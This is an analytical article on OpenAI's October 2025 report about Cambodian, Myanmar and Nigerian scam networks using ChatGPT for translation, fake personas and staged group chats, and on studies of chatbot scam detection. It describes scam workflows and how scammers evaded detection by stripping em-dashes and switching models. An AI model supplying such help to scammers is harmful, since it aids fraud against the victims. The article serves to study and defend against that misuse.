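# OpenAI's October 2025 report on scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria

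## Scam centres and their use of ChatGPT before October 2025

On 7 October 2025 OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of its periodic reports on misuse that it has detected and stopped. Five pages cover scam networks (groups of accounts that OpenAI attributes to a single operation) likely based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted the same day that scam operations in Cambodia and Myanmar had already made headlines for their size. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams.

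### Scam centres and the people inside them

A scam centre, or scam compound, is a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked and coerced, defraud people online. UN Human Rights' *A Wicked Problem* (2026), summarised in UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026), gives the fullest account of life inside. Survivors described compounds like small towns, some covering more than 500 acres, with armed guards and walls topped with barbed wire. Some contained supermarkets, casinos and brothels. Smaller operations run from an apartment, a hotel or a gated house. Separate units find targets, write scripts and move the money, usually through other people's bank accounts and then cryptocurrency.

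Chinese-led gangs run most of the region's compounds, according to a Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal carried as *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). The gangs rely on local protection. *Treasury Sanctions Southeast Asian Networks Targeting Americans with Cyber Scams* (US Department of Treasury, 2025) lists nine targets operating in Shwe Kokko, a Myanmar hub protected by an armed group called the Karen National Army, and ten more based in Cambodia. Survivors also told the UN that police entered compounds and took payments from managers. The gangs increasingly share suppliers. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, quotes a regional head of the UN's drugs and crime office comparing the model to corporate franchising, with the same networks selling money laundering, trafficked labour and stolen data.

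There is no reliable count of the workers. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under force, as UNOG Newsroom reported in *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The office's 2026 figure of at least 300,000 for South-East Asia covers people working in scam operations, a broader category than forced workers. Revenue and loss estimates are at least as rough. Some sources put annual revenue at about $64 billion worldwide. In a statement that Progressive Voice republished as *Imposing Sanctions on Online Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), the US government estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to South-East Asian operations in 2024.

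Many of the workers are victims themselves, recruited with what looks like a legitimate job offer abroad. After they arrive, the operators confiscate their passports, present a contract with unrealistic profit targets, and impose fines and "debts". One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. A Sri Lankan described being immersed for hours in a "water prison" after missing a monthly target. Shifts lasted up to 19 hours. Some families paid ransoms of tens of thousands of dollars after traffickers showed them the abuse by video call. Workers who are released are often detained for visa violations or prosecuted for frauds they committed under duress. For that reason, the office's recommendations, as listed by UN Geneva, include a legal rule against punishing trafficking victims for crimes their captors forced them to commit.

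This is strong evidence of how the coercion works but a weak basis for estimating how common it is. It comes from interviews with people who got out, and the survey that UN Human Rights ran alongside the interviews covered 19 survivors. Some workers may have known they were taking a dubious online job, though they did not expect detention or violence. OpenAI faces the same uncertainty when it bans an account. In a later case, it found conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts, but conceded that they did not reveal any particular individual's circumstances.

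### How the scams take money

In an investment scam, scammers persuade the target to pay into a fake trading platform or firm. Typically, the target opens a cryptocurrency account, buys currency with ordinary money, and deposits it on what looks like a trading site but is an account the scammers control. The scammers then tell the target that profits are growing. When the target tries to withdraw them, the scammers make an excuse, such as a fee that the target must pay first.

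Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, is an investment scam that begins with a relationship. The scammer builds affection or friendship over days or weeks, then mentions having made money by trading and offers to show the target how. By then, the advice seems to come from someone the target knows.

In a task scam, the scammer offers a fake job with good pay for trivial online work, such as liking videos or posting reviews. The target sees a balance of supposed earnings rise, but has to make a deposit to withdraw it, and then often another. The earnings don't exist, and targets generally lose their deposits.

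These schemes require a great deal of conversation, often in a language the worker does not speak well. A chatbot is useful for this, though none of the schemes needs AI.

### The Nigerian setting

Online fraud in Nigeria grew out of fraud that spread there in the 1980s, when the oil boom collapsed and jobs became scarce. The young men who now practise it online are called Yahoo Boys, and some train in "hustle kingdoms", informal schools for fraud. The motive is often economic. *Nigeria's Hustle Kingdom Trains Future Generations of Cybercriminals* (ADF Magazine, 2024) describes one graduate, a graphic designer, who complained that some clients never paid and others paid as little as $2 a job, while a scam can bring in thousands.

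Some Nigerian scammers may also be coerced. The Conversation's *Forced labour in West African cybercrime academies* describes spiritual or psychological coercion that works through fear and that outsiders cannot see, unlike the locked doors, armed guards and confiscated documents of South-East Asia. The article warns that courts may miss this coercion because they expect it to look as it does in Asian compounds.

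The Nigerian and Asian scam industries also overlap. On 10 December 2024 Nigeria's anti-graft agency raided a seven-storey building in Lagos and arrested 792 people, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipino nationals, according to The Citizen's *Almost 800 arrested over Nigerian crypto-romance scam*. The foreigners reportedly trained Nigerian accomplices to start romance and investment scams and used the accomplices' identities to commit fraud (Global Voices, *Cybercrime schools in Nigeria*, 2025). So a scam's location in Nigeria does not by itself show whether it is local or an offshoot of the Asian syndicates.

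### What OpenAI had reported by August 2025

OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, which focused on five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia rather than on scams. The groups had used OpenAI's models for translation, research and basic coding, and OpenAI judged that the models gave them only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work.

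A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) included two scams that appeared to originate in Cambodia. The first was a romance-baiting network whose operators worked mainly in Chinese. They commented on real people's Facebook, X and Instagram posts, some of them months or years old. Their accounts used photographs of young women, at least some of which were copied from real models or influencers. The typical target was a man over 40, often in a medical profession, and the favourite topic was golf. OpenAI did not give the targets' nationality, and the operators translated between Chinese and either Japanese or English, though some later accounts describe the targets as American.

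Writing the opening comments was the smaller part of what the network did with ChatGPT. More often the operators pasted in lines from a running chat and had them translated in one direction or the other. Sometimes they asked for a reply in a particular voice, such as that of a flirty young woman, and supplied a biography with a name, a job, hobbies and a sideline in online investment. OpenAI reconstructed the sequence from these requests:

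- a public comment, often ending in a question;
- direct messages, then a move to a more private app, often within days;
- growing intimacy, with excuses whenever the target asked for photographs;
- talk of large profits from currency, cryptocurrency or gold, credited to a relative in finance;
- a transfer into a trading app, and an excuse each time the target tried to withdraw.

The same conversations showed OpenAI some of the results. Many attempts failed, with targets calling out the scam or telling the scammer to go away. Other chats mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether the money was sent, but thought some of the targets had probably paid.

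The second case was a task scam, which OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta. The operators used ChatGPT to translate between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours, and a "mentor" then taught the target to post 25 to 35 five-star reviews a day on websites imitating luxury brands. Once the displayed earnings had grown enough, the mentor demanded an "activation fee" and, if necessary, urged the target to borrow it from friends or family.

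OpenAI described a larger task scam, which it named "Wrong Number", in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The operators, again Chinese speakers likely in Cambodia, worked in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. They texted a job offer to an apparently random set of British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. They moved anyone who answered to WhatsApp and then to a mentor on Telegram. The pay they offered was implausibly high, at more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand.

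OpenAI developed its terms for the three stages of a scam from this case and used them again in October. The *ping* is the first contact. In the *zing*, scammers stir emotion, here enthusiasm, through talk of bonuses, a running total of earnings and sometimes a small real payment. In the *sting*, they take the money, in this case through a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a cryptocurrency purchase that the target had to send to a "merchant".

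ChatGPT wrote the initial text message, but the routine WhatsApp greeting that followed does not appear to have come from OpenAI's models, presumably because the same text could be sent to everyone. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate live conversations. OpenAI had only indirect evidence of the harm, from "employees" demanding refunds and complaints elsewhere online.

In August 2025, WhatsApp announced that it had worked with Meta and OpenAI to disrupt a Cambodian scam centre that offered payment for fake likes, a scooter-rental pyramid scheme and cryptocurrency investments (Meta, *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams*, 2025). This was probably the same operation as "Wrong Number", which also involved TikTok likes and scooters. The announcement also reports 6.8 million banned WhatsApp accounts, which is WhatsApp's total for all scam centres in the first half of 2025,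 though press reports can easily attribute it to the joint case.

### Reuters's interviews and phishing test

All of these cases came from companies describing activity on their own services. In September 2025, Reuters published accounts from people who had worked in scam centres. Its main witness was Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who had accepted a customer service job in Bangkok but, by his account, spent four months in KK Park, a fortified complex on the Myanmar side of the Thai border. He described a room of hundreds of forced labourers at desktop computers, many of them using the free version of ChatGPT.

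Okindo targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their advertisements on property websites. He posed as a wealthy investor, such as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer, who had made money from cryptocurrency. His bosses supplied a day-by-day script for a week of conversation. He used ChatGPT for anything the script didn't cover. It gave him local expressions, and when an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular American town, he copied the question into the chatbot and sent back a credible answer. His quota was to persuade two agents a day to deposit money. Workers who missed the quota faced beatings and shocks from electric batons.

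Reuters could not independently verify the full details of Okindo's account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds in 2025. His story also broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers Reuters had interviewed. OpenAI declined to discuss his account. It told Reuters that it "actively works to identify and disrupt scam-related misuse of ChatGPT", that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules, and that its investigators cut off violators.

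Two Burmese men told Reuters anonymously that they had used ChatGPT in other compounds. One, who had worked on romance scams in 2022, when ChatGPT first came out, said it had transformed the job. He could court dozens of targets at once with generated poems and flirtatious messages, and he said they trusted him more. His account is the most direct testimony from the period that AI made a scammer more productive, but it is one man's recollection and doesn't include figures for what he earned before and after.

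Reuters tested whether chatbots could write effective phishing emails, which use deception to extract information or money. Carrier Management reprinted the report with a note on its methods. Reporters used popular chatbots to generate several dozen emails aimed at older people, then chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, which came from five of the bots. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, sent several of the nine to each of 108 older volunteers in California. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

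ChatGPT's zero is weak evidence that its emails were safer, since the sample was small and Heiding had not designed the test to compare chatbots. The 11% also doesn't measure uplift, which is how much AI increases the amount of fraud or the money made per fraud. Measuring that would have required also sending the volunteers emails written by people, and the test included none. Reuters mentioned that clients of the security firm Proofpoint fooled their own employees with 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. That figure is not directly comparable because it is a rate per email among office workers, while the 11% is a share of retirement-age volunteers who each received several hand-picked messages.

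An earlier study led by Heiding did compare phishing emails from ChatGPT with emails written by people. It found that ChatGPT's emails could be just as effective at getting university students to click. If that holds outside the experiment, AI mostly helps criminals by letting them produce more emails at lower cost. But scam centres make their money through weeks of conversation rather than a single click, and by October 2025 nobody had published a comparable test of those conversations.

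## What the October 2025 report found and whom OpenAI banned

OpenAI's main finding in its October report about the scam networks it had disrupted over the previous three months was that they used ChatGPT to do familiar work faster. Some scammers who misuse OpenAI's models work alone, while others belong to large, persistent operations with likely links to organised crime.

### What ChatGPT did at each stage of a scam

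In October, OpenAI extended the terms ping, zing and sting from the June task scam to scams in general. The ping is still the first contact, but the zing now includes stirring panic about an imminent loss as well as enthusiasm, and the sting includes taking valuable information as well as money. The terms therefore fit a text message about an unpaid parking fine, which frightens the target and may be meant to obtain their card details. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, used that example in a conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, available as OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

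Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's scam investigations, had gone through the stages in an earlier talk in the same series, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) of 1 October. Stubbs listed these uses of AI:

- **Ping:** generating and translating bulk messages, and building websites.
- **Zing:** suggesting persuasion tactics, and helping to create fake personas for social media.
- **Sting:** researching targets, setting up fake investment platforms, and advising on bank transfers or large cryptocurrency payments.

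The list combines what OpenAI saw across many networks, and few scams would have used ChatGPT for all of it. Scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. Stubbs later said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that the most common misuse was translating a victim's message and getting help with the reply. This suggests that scammers used ChatGPT more for conversations with victims than for first contact, as the June network had.

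### The fake firms, the Myanmar centre and the Nigerian advertisers

Two of the October operations, one likely in Cambodia and one likely in Nigeria, posed as investment firms. They created websites and online ads, and ran social media accounts in the names of supposed trading experts, who invited people to join private messaging groups. The scammers then promised high returns without risk and tried to get targets to pay into fictitious trading platforms. Both operations mainly used ChatGPT to write and translate correspondence, produce text for their websites and accounts, and do basic research. Stubbs gave the example of looking up a teacher's annual salary in a particular country. A scammer could use the figure to decide how much to ask for or to make a persona more believable, but many other people have reason to look it up.

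Stubbs called the two operations separate but said their methods were very similar. OpenAI does not say whether they were connected. Foreign syndicates do train Nigerian accomplices, as the Lagos raid of December 2024 indicated, but the two groups could also have copied the same well-known scheme.

The Myanmar centre used ChatGPT to run the business as well as the scams. Staff used it to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. These requests are good evidence of a large operation whose workers lived on site, but they don't show whether the workers were free to leave. Some operators asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams, which either a trafficked worker afraid of prosecution or a willing one weighing the risks might ask. OpenAI does not say who asked or what ChatGPT answered.

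Using a chatbot for office work also exposes an operation to investigators. OpenAI had made this point in June about a suspected North Korean scheme to get remote jobs by deception. Using AI at every step probably made the schemers more efficient, but it also let OpenAI see the whole process.

One likely Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and employees of nonexistent trading firms, then to write social media messages in those characters' voices. The scammers often pasted in what appeared to be messages from targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in character, which saved them more work than translation would.

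The pasted messages show that people replied, but replies alone are weak evidence that anyone paid. In the February cases, many replies came from targets who were sceptical or had recognised the scam. Derek B. Johnson, however, took the messages as a sign that the scheme was somewhat successful in *OpenAI*, his CyberScoop news story on the report.

The operators of an investment scam very likely run from Nigeria asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America, on masking their own location, and on avoiding the platforms' restrictions. They pointed ChatGPT to a platform's public terms of service and asked whether their proposed ads complied. An honest advertiser might do the same, but the request to mask their location is more suspicious, though it too can have innocent explanations. OpenAI does not report whether the ads ran.

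### The staged group chat

OpenAI had unusually good evidence about another operation likely based in Cambodia, because it had the scammers' requests to ChatGPT and one of its investigators received their messages. As in June, the scammers probably reached an investigator by chance. According to Nimmo, scam networks seem to text everyone on very long lists of known phone numbers.

The scam went as follows:

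1. The scammers generated text messages with ChatGPT and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers.
2. The messages invited people to join WhatsApp groups with names that resembled a legitimate investment firm's.
3. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts talking about investment. One posed as the "investment expert", and the others as investors with different amounts of confidence and experience.
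4. Eventually, the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

In OpenAI's terms, the text message is the ping and the group chat is the zing. The expert's suggestion leads into the sting, though OpenAI does not describe a demand for payment in this case.

The scammers controlled every account in the conversation and had translated all of it from Chinese in a single block. In an ordinary scam chat, they have to translate one message at a time because they can't know what the target will say next. Here the target only had to watch, so one request to ChatGPT could supply the lines for all six or so accounts, and the scammers could presumably reuse the conversation in other groups. OpenAI thinks they wanted to give the impression of a lively group of successful traders. The range of characters may have helped, since a nervous investor can voice the newcomer's doubts and a more experienced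 one can answer them.

OpenAI attributes the Chinese original to the scammers but doesn't say whether they used AI to write it. In the June case, at least one user asked ChatGPT to invent an entire conversation between several people discussing their earnings. If the October scammers wrote their own script, ChatGPT only translated it into English. Swindlers planted enthusiastic accomplices in crowds long before AI, but machine translation lets a Chinese-speaking team do this in a language that perhaps none of them speaks well.

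### "Old tricks, AI tools"

OpenAI concluded that in most of the scam activity, scammers added AI to methods they already used. All the scam operations it had banned in 2025 used AI primarily as "a scaling and efficiency tool".

In the same report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave the hacking groups novel capabilities, meaning capabilities beyond what was already publicly available. It did not write this about the scams. But Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters on a call that "across every case" OpenAI had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, a news story about the call.

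Scammers can do more harm without any new capability in that sense. A worker who doesn't know English can use ChatGPT to defraud English speakers, even if the scam is decades old. How much this adds depends on what the worker would have used otherwise, such as a translation program or a bilingual colleague. OpenAI doesn't make that comparison or estimate the time saved, the extra messages sent or the extra money taken. "Efficiency" describes why scammers used ChatGPT, but the size of the gain is unknown.

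In the 1 October talk, Stubbs contrasted these uses with deepfakes, such as a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the target's boss. OpenAI had found isolated cases of deepfakes, but the vast majority of the scam activity it saw was more mundane and, in Stubbs's view, in some ways more worrying. This is a reasonable description of ChatGPT misuse but a less reliable one of AI scams in general, because scammers can make fake voices and videos with other companies' tools. A Russian propaganda operation in the October report similarly used ChatGPT to write video prompts that were apparently meant for another model.

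### Missing numbers and uncertain locations

For the October scam cases, OpenAI doesn't give the number of banned accounts or victims, or estimate losses. It ended each hacking case with a section headed "Impact", but included none for the scams, although it had for earlier ones. In *Task scam* (2025), which covers one of the February cases, OpenAI inferred from sceptical replies and targets who stopped responding that the scam probably succeeded with few of the people it reached. OpenAI gave rough estimates again in 2026. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, the scammers' own messages suggested hundreds of targets.

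The report's examples cover between four and six operations. The Cambodian operation that posed as an investment firm may be the same one that wrote the fake biographies or the one that staged the group chat, and the two descriptions of Nigerian scams may concern a single group. OpenAI does not say how many other operations it banned.

Some other companies at least publish the total number of accounts they ban. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of the year. That figure covers all violations of its rules, so outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts belonged to scammers, but it gives them some idea of the scale of enforcement.

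OpenAI says the Cambodian operations were "likely" in Cambodia, the Nigerian advertisers "very likely" in Nigeria, and the Myanmar centre "highly likely" in Myanmar. Stubbs had used "almost certainly" for the Myanmar centre six days before the report came out. OpenAI does not define these terms, so it is unclear whether "highly likely" is meant to be stronger than "very likely".

The report also doesn't explain how OpenAI determined the scam networks' locations. For one hacking group, by contrast, OpenAI listed the operators' use of Korean, working hours that matched particular time zones, and overlaps with another security firm's research, yet declined to attribute the activity to North Korea. The closest thing to such evidence in the scam cases is the Chinese original of the staged chat, which suggests that the operators spoke Chinese but not which country they were in. OpenAI may be withholding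 its evidence so that scammers don't learn what to hide, but outsiders cannot check the locations from what it has published.

### How OpenAI decided whom to ban

Many of the scammers' requests to ChatGPT look innocent on their own, because legitimate businesses also translate messages to clients, create websites and manage accounts. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone". Blocking all such requests would shut out ordinary users, but OpenAI would miss most of the scammers' activity if it blocked only openly criminal ones. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each message separately.

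Translating a Chinese conversation about investment is harmless in itself, but the request looks suspicious once investigators know that the same operation is writing bulk text messages that lead strangers to a WhatsApp group, where the translated conversation appears as if it were live. Stubbs said that the team combines OpenAI's models with human expertise and detailed investigation. OpenAI has not said which signals it relied on in the October cases, or how much evidence it requires before a ban.

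With this approach, a network may get a lot of work done before the pattern becomes clear. OpenAI also has to examine what people write to ChatGPT, and Gizmodo said the report showed a "tightrope" between preventing misuse and reassuring users about their privacy.

It is also unclear how often ChatGPT refused to help the scammers. OpenAI says that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, but it says so in a passage about hacking. Flossman told reporters much the same about the report as a whole. OpenAI describes no refusals in the scam cases, even where the Nigerian operators asked how to mask their location and get around the platforms' restrictions.

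### Working with Meta

When OpenAI bans a scammer's ChatGPT accounts, the scammer keeps the phone numbers, websites and messaging accounts, which other companies have to deal with. Meta had explained in August that scam centres often move a target through many platforms during a single scam, so only a small part of it is visible on each one.

The October report cites OpenAI's cooperation with Meta as an example of why companies should share information, but it links to earlier exchanges. In the first, OpenAI told Meta about the romance-baiting network that it later described in its February report. According to Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024), this led Meta's investigators to a new compound, apparently in Cambodia, that was targeting people in Japanese and Chinese. Meta later supplied the tip behind the February task scam case. In the October case, Meta's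 WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, but OpenAI does not say whether its information prompted the bans.

### How the scammers responded

OpenAI found that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Some of the likely Cambodian operations told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes, which many people had come to see as a sign of AI writing. They may have been reacting to bans or just to the online discussion about dashes. One network also appears to have removed them by hand. Nimmo pointed out that this can backfire, because deleting a dash without adding other punctuation leaves a garbled sentence, which gives investigators a new sign to look for.

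After WhatsApp banned its groups, the operation behind the staged chat generated messages telling targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. It sent one of these messages to the OpenAI investigator. The bans had removed the groups, but the scammers could still contact the people who had been in them.

Scammers can also switch to another company's AI. Zohaib Ahmed, who heads the deepfake detection firm Resemble AI, told IT Brew (2025) that the report showed bad actors "hopping between models when they get banned". He argued that the industry needs more detection tools, which his company sells. His point about switching is still sound, but the report's examples are propaganda and hacking groups, not scam networks.

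Nimmo said that after OpenAI banned one of the propaganda operations in 2024, the operation's social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks, then began posting again with text that did not come from OpenAI's models. Some months later, Anthropic announced that it had caught the same operation using Anthropic's models. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for a scam network. A scam centre that mainly needs translation might recover much sooner, since many other tools can translate.

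## The estimate that ChatGPT spots scams more often than it serves them

While OpenAI's investigators were tracking scammers, they saw many people asking ChatGPT whether something was a scam. OpenAI estimated that these scam checks were up to three times as common as scammers' use of ChatGPT. It published the comparison three times in about two weeks, worded differently each time.

### Three versions of the ratio

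The estimate first appeared in late September 2025 in an OpenAI newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, which attributes it to Stubbs. In his talk on 1 October, Stubbs referred to "up to three times as many" interactions, then restated this "in more accessible terms" as three people for every attempt by a scammer. The October report, whose scam chapter is also online as OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), compares how often people use ChatGPT to spot scams with how often they use it to run them.

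| Version | Protective use | Scam use | "Up to"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI newsletter, late September | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | No |
| OpenAI talk, 1 October | Scam-detection interactions | Interactions with scammers | Yes, but not in the restatement |
| OpenAI report, 7 October | Times ChatGPT is used to identify scams | Times it is used for scams | Yes |

These versions can give very different ratios. Suppose three people each send ChatGPT two messages about a suspicious text, while one scammer sends it 200 messages to translate conversations with targets. The people checking for scams outnumber the scammer three to one, but the scammer sent 200 of the 206 messages. If an "interaction" is a whole conversation, the ratio is probably somewhere in between. OpenAI does not define "interaction" or "attempt", so it is unclear which ratio it calculated.

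"Up to" also matters, because it makes three to one the maximum, and the true ratio could be lower. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), published on OpenAI's own website, dropped the phrase and reported three times more scam-detection interactions than attempts at misuse. SiliconANGLE and Scripps News also dropped it, and compared identifying scams with *creating* them. That comparison is narrower than OpenAI's, since scammers mostly use ChatGPT for tasks such as translation. CyberScoop kept the original wording and presented the ratio as OpenAI's estimate. None of the three outlets tested the ratio.

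### How many messages this involves

According to the newsletter, scam checks account for around 15 million messages a month worldwide. If OpenAI counted both uses in messages, a ratio of at most three to one implies at least 5 million messages a month used for scams. At two to one, there would be 7.5 million. These are inferences, not OpenAI's figures, and they don't hold if the ratio counts people or conversations. The 15 million messages may also include follow-up questions, so there may be fewer separate checks.

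Either number is a tiny share of the messages sent to ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed a sample of conversations with OpenAI's cooperation. United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts the total in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 75 billion a month. Scam checks therefore made up roughly one in 5,000 messages, and the inferred minimum for scam use would be about one in 15,000. Both shares are approximate, partly because the study covers only consumer accounts and OpenAI does not say which accounts its 15 million includes.

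The 15 million figure is also hard to reconcile with a survey in the same newsletter, in which 36% of American adults said they had used AI to help spot a scam. That would be more than 90 million people in the United States alone. Perhaps most of them had done it only once or twice, or with another company's tool, and some may have overstated their use.

### What the ratio leaves out

OpenAI has not published its method. Stubbs said the estimate came from analysis done over "the last couple of weeks", but did not say what period the data covered, how OpenAI recognised each kind of use, or whether it examined all conversations or a sample.

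Scam checks are probably much easier to recognise than scams. Someone who asks "Is this a scam?" states their purpose, while many of the scammers' requests fall in OpenAI's "gray zone". OpenAI can count only the misuse it recognises, so the true ratio of scam checks to scam use is likely to be lower than the one it measured. If it recognised half of the scam use, a measured ratio of three to one would really be one and a half to one, and if it recognised a third, the two uses would be equally common. OpenAI could also have counted honest business messages as misuse, but missed scams are probably the bigger problem.

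The estimate refers only to ChatGPT, so it may also exclude scams run through the API, the paid interface that other software uses to call OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI described a fake dating service, very likely run from Cambodia, that used both ChatGPT accounts and an automated chatbot built on the API.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT prevents more harm than it enables. The scammers behind the staged group chat could send one generated text message to thousands of phones, while a scam check usually protects one person at most. Some scam uses also reach only one person, such as a translated reply in a private chat. People who check a message are already suspicious, and many might have ignored it anyway. Others may ask only after they have paid. OpenAI does not estimate victims' losses or how much money the checks saved.

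Whatever the ratio, the checks show that people want help spotting scams. OpenAI also says that for every scam operation in the report, it saw ChatGPT help people identify the scam correctly and advise them on how to stay safe. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can recognise these scams and that some of the networks' targets were asking it for help. To calculate an accuracy rate, OpenAI would also have to count the times ChatGPT called one of these scams harmless and the times it called a harmless message a scam.

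Stubbs said in the talk that giving everyone an easy and reliable way to check for scams would prevent far more harm than banning scammers. Whether he is right depends partly on how reliable the answers are.

### How well chatbots detect scams

The academic test closest to a real scam check comes from the University of Florida. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 text conversations that Reddit users had reported as scams between June 2020 and December 2025. They gave the text to four AI models and asked, "Does this text look like a scam or not?" The models could answer only "scam" or "not scam".

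GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when it published the estimate, missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, a free model from Meta, missed 6.9% and raised false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless conversations. A model trained specifically to detect fraud raised the most false alarms, on 60.2% of harmless conversations. GPT-5 raised relatively few. But OpenAI's system, which the researchers used through Microsoft's cloud service, refused to assess nearly 4% of the scam messages because of "inappropriate content" such as swearing. Lu and Butler point out that scammers could exploit this by adding profanity.

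All four models were worst at spotting wrong-number scams, which begin with a text apparently meant for someone else. They also did poorly on romance scams. Many South-East Asian scam centres use this slow, conversational approach. The models were much better at spotting fake delivery notices and toll charges, which tend to follow templates.

GPT-5's miss rate probably exaggerates how often ChatGPT would mislead someone. In a normal conversation, ChatGPT can express doubt or ask what happened next, which a one-word answer doesn't allow. Some of the texts may not have been recognisable as scams, or may not have been scams. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues labelled 1,270 Reddit posts asking whether something was a scam in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026). They judged 118 harmless and 436 impossible to decide from the text. But if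 18.8% were the right figure, every million checks of real scams would produce 188,000 wrong answers, and some users might pay scammers because ChatGPT had reassured them.

Topcuoglu and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Ariel University and the security company Gen Digital, also tested nine models on 2,742 real messages, including these posts. The models had to label each message "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The best two, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's o1, were right 65% and 64% of the time. Labelling everything a scam would have scored 47%. These figures are not comparable with the Florida ones, because calling an undecidable message a scam counted as wrong, even though that might be the safer answer. The OpenAI models were also older than GPT-5. Tailored prompts raised a small Llama model's score from 50% to 57% but could make o1 worse.

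False alarms are harder to measure because the result depends on which harmless messages the researchers choose. Llama 3.3's 0.5% false-alarm rate comes from general conversations between people, which look little like the messages someone would ask ChatGPT to check. For *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), researchers wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin the way a scam might. Their system, a purpose-built detector rather than a general chatbot, wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%), including two of the ten innocent wrong-number conversations.

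General models can raise false alarms much more often than that. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models scored 0.97 and 0.87 for accuracy at detecting scams. The weaker one, Google's Gemini, labelled 351 harmless messages as scams, apparently out of 1,426, or about a quarter. Someone who gets many false alarms may miss a real job offer or bank notice, or learn to ignore the warnings.

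Scam checks also depend on the user suspecting something. Squire's *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?* describes how F-Secure, which sells security software, tested what happens when the user doesn't. The company wrote 35 scenarios in four versions each, from an innocent question to a fully described scam. One scenario began with a question about how to use a Bitcoin cash machine. Later versions added that the user wanted to pay a tax bill, then that there was a penalty to avoid, and finally that a text message had told them they owed the money. F-Secure put each version to ChatGPT and Gemini several times and had Anthropic's Claude score all 840 answers for how clearly they warned the user. F-Secure found that Claude's scores agreed strongly with human ones.

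The chatbots flagged about 95% of the fully described scams, but also gave warnings on about one in five harmless questions. Squire considers these extra warnings mostly a benefit. F-Secure sells scam protection, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses in chatbots and encouraging caution, but it published its code and all the answers so that others can check them.

The average doesn't show some serious failures. One user in the test asked for the fastest way to scratch the silver coating off 20 gift cards so they could read them to "this guy over the phone". Scammers often collect money this way, but both chatbots offered scratching tips every time. The answers also sometimes changed between attempts, which matters because a real user would probably ask only once. When F-Secure asked ChatGPT three times about a job reshipping parcels, a common front for moving criminal proceeds, it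 gave the strongest possible warning twice and no warning the other time.

The 95% figure and GPT-5's 18.8% miss rate are compatible because the two tests measured different things. F-Secure's questions included the warning signs, while many of the Reddit conversations may have contained few. ChatGPT is therefore probably most useful to people who can describe the whole situation, and least useful early in a romance-baiting scam, when the only evidence is that a stranger is being friendly.

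### The partnerships that followed

OpenAI promoted scam checks from the start. In the newsletter that introduced the ratio, it also announced a multi-year programme with AARP, an American organisation for older people, and AARP's technology-training arm. The newsletter's survey suggests a reason, since 78% of older Americans were concerned about scams but only 16% had used AI to help spot one. Nearly two-thirds said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool.

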